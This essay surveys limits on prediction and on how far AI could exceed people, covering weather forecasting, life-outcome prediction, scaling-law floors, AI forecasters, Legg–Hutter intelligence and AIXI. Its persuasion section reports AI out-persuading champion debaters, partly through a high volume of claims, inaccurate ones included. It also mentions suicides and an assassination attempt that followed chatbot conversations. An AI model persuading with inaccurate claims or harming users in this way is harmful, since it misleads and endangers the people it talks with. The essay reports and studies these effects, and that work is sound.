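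AI weather models also lack the rapid growth of small errors on which Lorenz's argument depends. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The models learn the average effect of these motions on large weather patterns but not the rapid errors they cause. Small errors grew slowly in the version of Pangu-Weather with a 24-hour time step, and its forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the 1-hour version, where small errors grew much faster. The 1-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, which gives its own errors more chances to build up. But the team found the same pattern in a simplified mathematical system, where a model trained on complete data forecast the large scales about seven times less accurately than one trained on coarse data.

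*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that four AI models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts also struggle to reproduce this rapid early growth. Slow error growth inside an AI model is therefore weak evidence that errors grow slowly in the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim suggested in their first paper that small motions may affect large weather patterns less than Lorenz thought. Forecasts made without hindsight that regularly stayed useful for three or four weeks would be much stronger evidence for this, but their experiments do not provide any.

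Forecasters can still improve their predictions by choosing more carefully what to observe. In simulations of two winter storms, Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that the largest starting errors were in the broad weather patterns. They concluded that these errors may often limit regional forecasts more than tiny disturbances do. Better observations of the broad patterns could then help even if the smallest motions remained unobservable.

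The limit also depends on what people want to predict. Lorenz noted that slow changes, such as those in sea temperature, might let forecasters predict whether a winter will be colder than normal even when they can't predict its daily weather. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained an AI model to forecast only the slowly changing parts of the weather. Five to six weeks ahead, its forecasts were better on several measures than the leading European weather centre's physics-based forecasts.

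### Predicting how children's lives turn out

No theory like Lorenz's sets a limit on predicting individual lives, so the evidence comes mainly from attempts to predict them. The largest was the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. It used a study that had interviewed more than 4,200 American families six times, from a child's birth to age 15. The organisers gave researchers the data up to age nine, nearly 13,000 items per family, and the age-15 results for some families. Their task was to predict six age-15 results for the rest, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

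*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that 160 teams built models, many using machine learning. The best predictions were not very accurate and were only slightly better than those of a simple model with four predictors. Compared with guessing the average for everyone, the best models removed about 20% of the squared error for school grades and for material hardship, and about 5% for the other four outcomes. A 20% reduction in squared error makes the typical error only about 11% smaller.

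The size of the error depended much more on which family the teams were predicting than on the method they used, so a better algorithm might have gained little from the same data. But all the teams shared that data, so their similar results do not show that the children's lives were unpredictable. More recent data might also have improved the predictions. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) suggests that the six-year gap between the data and the outcomes may partly explain the errors.

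Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed members of 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, to find out where the errors came from. They spoke separately to the young people and their main carers about the young person's life since birth, and used the interviews to illustrate how prediction error can be divided into irreducible error and learning error.

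Irreducible error arises when families that look the same in the data have different outcomes. Suppose two children have identical records at age nine, but one later has a grade average of 2.4 and the other 3.4. The best prediction for both is 2.9, which is wrong by half a grade point for each child. No algorithm can do better without information that distinguishes them. In Nautilus' *Can the path of a child's life*, Lundberg gives the example of a parent who dies after the researchers have collected their data. Surveys can also miss existing circumstances, such as help from a neighbour, and more detailed questions could reduce that part of the error.

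Learning error arises when the data contain a useful pattern but the algorithm fails to find it. An algorithm cannot learn how thousands of answers combine from only a few thousand families, so data on more families could improve predictions even without new survey questions. The Challenge shows a practical limit for that survey and that number of families, but the theoretical limit could be much higher. The results do not show how much of the error was of each type.

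### The constant in language-model scaling laws

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large collection of text. Researchers measure a model's error, called the loss, by how little probability the model assigned to the token that came next. If that probability was q, the loss is log₂(1/q) bits. The loss is zero if the model assigned the token a probability of 100%, and one bit if it assigned 50%.

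This measure divides in the same way as the Brier score. Suppose that, after a certain sentence opening, writers choose "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%. A perfect model assigns those probabilities and has an average loss of 0.881 bits. A model that assigns 60% and 40% has an average loss of 0.912 bits. The 0.881 bits are the entropy of the writers' choice, and the extra 0.031 bits are the second model's own error.

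Larger models with more training data have lower losses, and researchers describe the trend with formulas called scaling laws. The best-known is the Chinchilla law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The last two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, leaving the constant E. If the formula held at every scale, E would be the entropy of the text.

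Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69 nats per token, or about 2.4 bits. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI refitted the formula to data they had reconstructed from the original paper and got 1.82 nats. At roughly four bytes per token, both estimates are between 0.6 and 0.7 bits per byte. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) used newer models and different text to estimate a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. The best model it measured, Kimi-K2-Base from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached 0.638. If the estimated floor is right, a perfect predictor's loss would be only 7% lower than this model's.

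Such estimates are extrapolations, and curves with very different floors can fit similar data. In the invented example below, one curve has a floor of 1 and the other has no floor. The curves agree exactly at two model sizes and differ by 6% at the size between those two.

| Relative model size | Loss with a floor of 1 | Loss with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
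| 1,000 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| Without limit | 1.00 | 0 |

With accurate measurements at many sizes, researchers can sometimes tell such curves apart. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted curves to six language models of different sizes, with and without a constant. Including the constant made the squared error nearly ten times smaller and changed the estimated rate of improvement almost twofold. The data therefore favoured a curve that flattens, but other formulas can flatten too. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models trained on computer code. The Chinchilla formula gave a substantial floor, while the other gave one close to zero.

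A scaling law can also fit better with a constant term even when the error has no floor above zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studied networks that compress a language model's internal signals and then reconstruct them. A large enough network of this type can reconstruct the signals perfectly, but the scaling law still fitted much better with a constant. The researchers did not fully understand why, but suggested that some parts of the signals have so little structure that the networks improve on them very slowly.

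The entropy of text also depends on how much preceding text the model has. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measured how uncertainty about the next token falls as that text gets longer. The estimate of 0.593 bits per byte was for a context of 512 bytes, or less than 100 words. The floor would be lower for a model given the whole document or the writer's identity. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) separates uncertainty that more context can resolve from uncertainty that is subjective and would remain. For example, a model could find the date of a meeting in earlier emails, but might never be able to predict whether the writer will end with "regards" or "best wishes".

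Even a proven minimum error for predicting text would limit only text prediction. It would measure how unpredictable writers are, and a model does not need to predict a mathematician's wording to find a better proof.

### What a smaller error is worth

The value of a better prediction depends on whether it changes what someone does. Suppose a fruit grower can protect an orchard from frost for £50,000, and a frost would otherwise destroy £100,000 of fruit. Protection is worthwhile when the chance of frost is above 50%. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 60% leads the grower to the same decision as a forecast of 70%, so the more accurate forecast is worth no more to the grower.

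If protection costs £65,000, the grower should pay for it only when the chance of frost is above 65%. A grower who trusts the 60% forecast does nothing and loses £70,000 on average, while one with the perfect forecast spends £65,000. The Brier score still improves by only 0.01, but the perfect forecast now saves an average of £5,000 each time.

Language models with nearly the same average loss can also differ greatly in usefulness. Suppose one token in every 10,000 is the answer to a hard problem. A model that assigns the right answer a probability of 1% loses 6.6 bits on that token, and a model that assigns it 100% loses none. If they do equally well on the rest of the text, their average losses differ by less than 0.001 bits per token, even though the first model gives the right answer one time in a hundred and the second always gives it.

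## Forecasting world events and persuading people: are humans already near the limit?

In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that many real-world tasks, including these two, have a high irreducible error, and they think people are already close to it. If they are right, even a far more intelligent system could barely outperform people on these tasks.

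Narayanan and Kapoor think the main human weakness is speed. Chess depends on fast calculation, so engines beat grandmasters so thoroughly that a grandmaster with an engine can do little better than play the engine's moves. They argue that few real-world tasks depend so heavily on speed. When a task does, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and stay in charge of the rest.

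Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerns trained people, and they make it most strongly for teams, especially teams with simple automated tools. The prediction would fail only if AI outperformed these people "meaningfully", but they don't say by how much. They are also unsure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuasion and poor calibration in forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events that they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. If an AI won only because people's probabilities were a little too extreme, it would be unclear whether the prediction had failed, because a simple program could correct that fault.

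### AI against superforecasters

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, a small group of unusually accurate forecasters first identified by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Epoch AI points out that models cannot have seen the answers in training, because the questions are about future events. Half of the score comes from "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half comes from "market" questions, taken from websites where people bet on events or estimate their probability. Market questions are more often about one-off events that call for judgement, so they are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

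Superforecasters were clearly ahead of AI in October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. If the superforecasters' probabilities had been perfect, a gap of 0.02 would mean GPT-4.5's were typically off by about 14 percentage points. In a later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute put the gap at 0.017, or about one year of AI progress. It expected AI to catch up in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

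By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. AI had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May.

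The institute cautions that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. Its test for a difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the difference could easily be chance. This doesn't prove they are equally accurate, because a test with this much uncertainty could also miss a real difference.

The superforecasters made a single set of forecasts in 2024, on different questions from the ones today's AI systems answer, and ForecastBench adjusts everyone's scores for the difficulty of their questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with human performance at a single point in time. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

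The human score on market questions also depends on only 57 questions. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's code, explains that ForecastBench measures a market question's difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due. Someone who copied the price would therefore have an adjusted score of zero. The superforecasters scored −0.0173, so they beat the market price by that much on average. If a forecaster says 90% instead of 50% for one event that then happens, their average over 57 questions improves by 0.0042. Four such questions would account for nearly all of the superforecasters' lead over the market.

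In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters object that many of the benchmark's questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where AI benefits more from access to data than from judgement. They also point out that new AI systems enter every two weeks, so one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

An AI system can also get a good Brier score by repeating the market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed preprint from Vaticinus Research, found that leading models added almost no information to the price across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, and that larger models did no better. Superforecasters added about ten times as much, but that comparison covers only the one round with published human forecasts. The preprint appeared a month before the institute announced parity.

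There is some evidence that AI can improve on the crowd. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* describes a system that revises its estimate as it gathers evidence. On 400 past ForecastBench questions, it was the only AI method tested that significantly beat a simple baseline, which used the crowd's estimate for market questions and historical patterns for the rest. Its adjusted score was 71.0, compared with 70.9 for superforecasters, on a scale where 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect. But the events had already happened, so hints of the outcomes may have reached the system.

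### Tournaments and betting markets

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, so the human baseline is not out of date. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters were still ahead of the bots, which were close in accuracy to the combined forecast of the site's users. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that the best bots would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale, compared with 36 for the top professionals, and would catch up in about six months. He extrapolated the bots' score from a trend, then added nine months of progress to account for the software that forecasting companies build around their models.

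In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest with about fifty questions, people came first and second and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer cup, Preseen's bot was in 40th place, and only two of the people from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup and a 95% chance of winning one before 2030.

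Rankings change this much because fifty questions are too few to separate good forecasters. If every event has a 70% chance, someone who always says 60% will outscore someone who always says 70% over fifty questions more than one time in five. Beating many other entrants also usually takes luck as well as skill. A bot winning a single cup would therefore be only weak evidence that AI had overtaken the best human forecasters.

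It would provide even less evidence about teams. When people's errors differ, averaging their forecasts cancels some of them out. If the true chance is 70% and three people say 50%, 70% and 90%, two of them are off by 20 points, but the average of all three is exactly right. The superforecaster median on ForecastBench has some of this advantage. But team members could also divide up the research, challenge each other's reasoning and use software to check their estimates, and none of these comparisons tests AI against such a team.

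AI forecasters have reportedly made large profits. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander believes him but does not conclude that the system forecasts better than the best people. An AI system can bet on hundreds of markets a week, while a skilled person might spend hours finding one mispriced market and deciding what to bet. The founder did not expect to repeat the result because his system had already taken most of the easy money.

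AI can therefore make forecasting much faster and cheaper without making it more accurate. Alexander used a system from the company FutureSearch to estimate the probability that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It produced an estimate of 7% in five minutes, at a cost of $8. A human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the question. Hiring a team of superforecasters to research such a question could take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

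### Whether forecasters could be much better

AI might have matched superforecasters because neither can improve much further, or because AI is passing the human level on its way to a much higher one. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Alexander wrote for a group that expects very rapid AI progress, argues for the second possibility. The group accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why people should already be at the minimum, since evolution did not select them for accurate probability forecasts. Human forecasting has also improved repeatedly. Someone might have placed the limit at professional pundits in 1980, and later at individual superforecasters or teams of them, and would have been wrong each time.

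This history shows that earlier forecasters had room to improve, but not how much room is left. Each improvement may have been smaller than the last. The AI Futures Project concedes that there may not be much room to improve in forecasting, and calls forecasting a well-chosen example.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, claims that events are already falsifying the prediction. Its evidence on forecasting was that AI had passed the median member of the public but was about 20% behind superforecasters, which does not contradict a prediction about trained people. Its comparison with protein structure is a better argument. Human accuracy in predicting how proteins fold had levelled off at about 40%, and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, on a task that did not depend on fast reactions. Human performance can therefore stop improving well below the limit. But a protein's sequence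 largely determines its shape, whereas an election six months away partly depends on events that have not happened yet.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that they had never meant irreducible error to be fixed for all time. Better polling improves election forecasts, for example, and people may learn to forecast better from AI-assisted research. They claim that forecasting, unlike chess, does not benefit from huge amounts of computation, so a trained team with fairly simple tools can get almost everything out of the available information, and AI would have little to add.

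This makes the prediction compatible with large improvements in accuracy, as long as people improve too. But if a team may use the best AI forecaster, it can always match the AI by copying its answer, so no result could refute the prediction. The original wording allows only "simple automated tools", and a fair test would have to limit the team to those.

Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on most things but has not found a decisive refutation of this prediction. He says that if AI reaches the level of the best people and then stops improving, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that this level is special. If it keeps improving at the same rate, it should be well ahead of the best people by mid-2027. He expects the answer to be clear within two years.

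### AI against expert persuaders

Narayanan and Kapoor also apply the idea of irreducible error to persuasion, but it fits less well there. The main limit on a persuader is how firmly people hold to their views and interests, and nobody has a theory of how far the best possible argument could move them. The most direct evidence comes from contests between AI and skilled people.

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. They measured persuasion as the change in agreement compared with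 a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to champions. The researchers held a tournament among 1,154 people and invited the most persuasive tenth to compete against AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy issues, did an average of eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The third experiment added 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising company, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

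AI was more persuasive than every group:

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved people by about 13 to 14 points, roughly 40% more than the coached debaters did. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each person was, and found no good evidence that any of the 275 people in the first two experiments was more persuasive than AI.

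In two four-hour coaching sessions, 43 of the debaters used a tool that showed them how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind and what AI would have said in their place. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but they were only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could be chance. The last row of the table uses AI's results from the same experiment, and on that basis AI had led the debaters by 6.0 points before the coaching.

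The AI lost its advantage when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write an average of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Under these limits, the AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

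Speed therefore matters a great deal in written persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that slowness is an important human weakness, but wrong to suggest that it rarely matters outside tasks like chess. Limited patience does not explain the result, since people who held several conversations in a row did not become less persuasive.

The tie at human speed also leaves open a narrower version of their claim, that debaters and AI were both close to the most anyone could achieve with twelve claims and a few hundred words. Or the AI models may just have happened to be as good as the debaters, in which case later models could win even at human speed.

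The experiments did not test people with tools. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which also stopped debaters from pasting in prepared answers. Debaters also could not type while waiting for a reply. A team with a library of prepared arguments could make far more claims in the same time and might close some of the gap.

Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments, typically ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who responded, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. AI still led by 1.5 points. All of these results come from text conversations between strangers, with people who had volunteered for paid surveys. Hackenburg and colleagues note that salespeople or politicians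 might do better than the people they tested, and that people might also be more persuasive face to face or with someone who already trusts them.

### Whether giving to charity goes against self-interest

People lose nothing by changing their minds about UK policy, so the first three experiments do not test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. In the fourth, participants received a £1 bonus and had a conversation in which either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers tried to persuade them to give some of it to Save the Children. The canvassers' company had raised money for the charity for seven years.

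Compared with the control group, AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher after talking to AI, but most of AI's advantage came from larger gifts. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and asked again. Neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this second decision.

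Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected this kind of evidence. Their essay discusses an earlier evaluation that tested whether language models could persuade people to give up a £20 bonus to charity. They objected that people often donate voluntarily, so such a test does not show whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. The same objection applies to a £1 donation, where much less is at stake. The canvassing company had raised an average of about £36 from each donor in its earlier campaigns for Save the Children.

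Although the participants gave up money they would otherwise have kept, people's interests include more than money, and many donors are glad to have given. Persuasion goes against someone's interests more clearly when they would refuse if they understood the consequences, as with a scam. Claude was instructed to explain what donations achieve, which gives people a reason to donate that they may well endorse.

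*AI is Not Normal Technology* cites more serious examples, including suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, one of them by a fourteen-year-old boy, and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after talking to an AI companion. Acts like these are plainly against a person's interests. But it is hard to establish how far the chatbots caused them, and individual cases cannot show whether AI is more persuasive than a person with the same aim would have been. The critique also cites a 2025 experiment that, like the policy conversations, tested opinions. In one-to-one debates, GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than people when it was given personal information about its opponents.

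Researchers cannot ethically test whether AI is better than humans at persuading people to harm themselves or lose their savings. They could instead test persuasion with larger donations, or with games in which the persuader gains only when the listener loses. Neither would involve acts as dangerous as those Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

### Which parts of the prediction have held up

The forecasting prediction still held in July 2026, but only narrowly. AI had caught up with superforecasters sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute's central estimate, but was not meaningfully ahead of them. The institute planned to collect a new round of superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026. If AI clearly beat the superforecasters on the same geopolitical questions, the prediction would fail for trained individuals. The claim about teams with simple tools, which Narayanan and Kapoor made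 most strongly, would still need a separate test.

Their more general claim that people are already near the limit of persuasion has failed for short written conversations about policy. In these conversations, AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, even though the debaters had preparation, coaching and cash incentives. The specific prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests remains untested.

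## How far above human level a general system could go

People are close to the limit on some tasks and far from it on others, so no single task shows how far a general system could surpass them. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter have proposed a measure that covers every task a computer program could specify. The measure has a maximum, and the agent that would reach it has an exact mathematical definition, but nobody could build that agent.

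### The highest possible score

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with observations and rewards. Chess becomes an environment if the agent gets a reward for winning. The *Legg–Hutter score* of an agent π is

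Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Perfect performance in an environment that takes 10 bits to describe adds as much to the score as perfect performance in 1,024 environments that take 20 bits.

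The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, because it could only play chess, a complex environment that has very little weight in the measure. They show that it would score below a simple program that only records which actions have led to rewards in which situations. They do not count efficiency as part of intelligence. In their example, a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

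AIXI, an agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score by definition. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world and gives simpler ones more weight. As observations come in, it shifts the weight towards the environments that predicted them. It then chooses the action

a = argmax V*(h, a),

where h is everything the agent has done and seen so far, and V*(h, a) is the reward it can expect, averaged over all the weighted hypotheses, if it takes action a and plans as well as possible afterwards.

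This example shows how such an agent balances using what it knows against finding out more. Suppose it can press button A or button B in each of ten rounds. A always pays 0.6. The agent thinks there is an 80% chance that B always pays nothing and a 20% chance that B always pays 1. If there were only one round, the agent would press A, because B pays only 0.2 on average. With ten rounds, it tries B first, because trying B once and then keeping the better button earns an average of 6.32, while pressing A every time earns 6.

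Hutter proved that no agent earns a higher average reward than AIXI across all computable environments, weighted as AIXI weights them. A specialist can still beat AIXI on the specialist's own task. AIXI also learns from data very efficiently, using a prediction method from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. If a predictor that already knew the rules of an environment would make E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most about E plus a multiple of the square root of E.

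Even a perfect learner would make some unavoidable errors. In a game from *Universal Intelligence*, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time, and AIXI could do no better. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, the best guess is two heads, which is right 64% of the time. AIXI would have to learn the bias by watching the coins, as a person would, but no general learner could do so in many fewer tosses.

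### A maximum that depends on the programming language

The length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the programming language, which theorists call the reference machine. Legg and Hutter (2007) expected this choice to make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents, provided the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an unlucky choice can make AIXI perform very badly.

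In the two-button example, suppose the agent instead gives an 80% chance to the hypothesis that pressing B permanently ends all rewards. Trying B would then give an average total reward of 2 over the ten rounds, against 6 for pressing A, so the agent never tries it. It learns nothing about B by pressing A, so it keeps this belief indefinitely, even if B would have given a reward of 1 every time. Leike and Hutter show that, with some reference machines, AIXI holds this kind of belief about every action outside a fixed routine. AIXI then follows the routine as long as it expects more than some tiny amount of reward from it.

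Almost any ranking is therefore possible. Any program, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine, and an AIXI built with one machine can score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective", although they call the machines in their proofs unnatural. There is no agreed definition of a natural machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can overcome bad starting beliefs. But an agent that explores enough to learn every environment also has to try actions it expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

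Some critics reject the preference for simple environments altogether. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions in many environments but does not accept Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight.

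### What an uncomputable maximum shows

No computer, however fast, can compute AIXI's choices. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for its job requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which will eventually finish. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, found that no program can even keep revising its answer until it settles on AIXI's choice, partly because no finite calculation can confirm that two actions are exactly equal in value. A program can settle on an action that is almost the best, but nobody can tell when it has done so.

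In principle, an ordinary program could still come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. If later rewards count for less and less, it could store AIXI's choices for the early steps in a table and ignore the rest. But even with only two possible observations at each step, a table for 100 steps would need about 10^30 entries, and nobody has a way to work them out. Programs that approximate AIXI by brute force improve with more computing power, but steady improvement requires that power to grow very rapidly.

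Nobody knows where people are on this scale either. Legg and Hutter thought a person would do well in extremely simple environments but might not score much higher overall than some machine-learning programs, because the human brain is specialised for the human senses. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) worked on turning the score into a practical test, but a test can only sample the environments. The score cannot exceed 1, so if a person scored 0.2, no agent could score more than five times as much, even if it could do things no person could.

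AIXI's guarantees also cover computable environments in general, most of which have nothing to do with any task people care about. Restricting the measure to useful tasks would make it more relevant, but many of the proofs would no longer hold. AIXI therefore shows that general learning and planning have a theoretical limit, but not how far below it people are or how close a real machine could come.

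### From a median person to a whole research field

In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use a scale that runs from people up to AIXI. They define the lower levels by comparison with human performance and use the Legg–Hutter score as an informal guide. They work mainly at Google DeepMind.

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Matches the median person on most cognitive tasks |
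| Unnamed level in between | Matches human experts across a broad range of tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Outperforms very large groups of experts on virtually every task |
| AIXI | Has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, but nobody can compute it |

To count as an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Ten thousand such experts would put in 100,000 years of work, and the ASI would have to do better in perhaps a tenth of the time they took. AlphaFold does not qualify because it only predicts protein structures.

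According to Genewein and colleagues, digital systems have several advantages that grow with computing power. An AI system can read, write and think faster than a person, hold more in its working memory and move to better hardware. Copying everything it has learned takes minutes, whereas educating a new human expert takes decades. Many copies can then work on different problems and share what they learn with each other in detail. People also benefit from faster computers, but Genewein and colleagues expect AI systems to benefit more. They conclude that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count.

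Digital systems have disadvantages too. Brains may use a more energy-efficient form of computation. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep, general concepts because they can communicate only slowly and have to compress what they know. A machine that can transmit everything might never need such concepts.

Most of the listed advantages concern speed, memory and numbers. They would let a system do more work, but they do not show that it could get a better result on a task where people already have enough time. Genewein and colleagues also list limits that would apply to any system:

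| Limit | Why it would remain |
|---|---|
| Physics | No signal travels faster than light, and computation needs energy |
| Real time | Some experiments have no adequate simulation and take as long as they take |
| Physical work | Building things takes time, energy and materials |
| Ignorance | Measurements are imprecise and leave out relevant facts |
| Complexity | Some problems need more computation than any computer could perform |
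| Logic | No program can answer every well-defined mathematical question |

These limits rule out an all-knowing or all-powerful machine but settle few practical questions. An ASI could not play provably perfect chess, but engines already play so well without searching every line that the limit hardly matters. To show that a useful ability is out of reach, researchers would have to prove that even good approximations take too much computation. Håstad's result on MAX-3SAT is such a proof, but it covers only the worst cases. Genewein and colleagues add that for many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation can be is to find it and run it. They therefore cannot say whether an ASI could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

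### Reasons to expect a lot of room

One concrete argument that AI could far exceed human level compares the physical limits of brains and computers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs billions of cycles. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres per second, but light in an optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second. A brain has to fit inside a skull, and a much larger one would be slow to coordinate its parts because its signals are slow. A computer can fill a building. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, while a large data centre can draw millions of times as much.

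These figures show that a machine could do much more computation than a brain, but the benefit depends on the software. Computers in the 1990s already had a huge speed advantage but could not hold a conversation. A processor cycle is also not equivalent to a neuron firing, because tens of billions of neurons work at the same time.

Evolution gives a more direct reason to think the brain's design is not the best possible. It keeps changes that help animals reproduce, and it cannot scrap a design and start again. Humans also became able to build a technological civilisation only recently in evolutionary terms. A species whose intelligence rises gradually will probably start building one soon after it is able to, so Bostrom suggests that humans are close to the least intelligent species that could have done so. If he is right, they are very unlikely to be close to the most intelligent species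 possible as well.

Bostrom distinguishes three ways to surpass people. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could do the thinking for a four-year doctorate in about three and a half hours. By definition, a person with enough time could achieve anything it could, so it would beat people only where time is short. In the persuasion experiments, for example, AI lost its lead over champion debaters when it had to write at roughly their speed and length.

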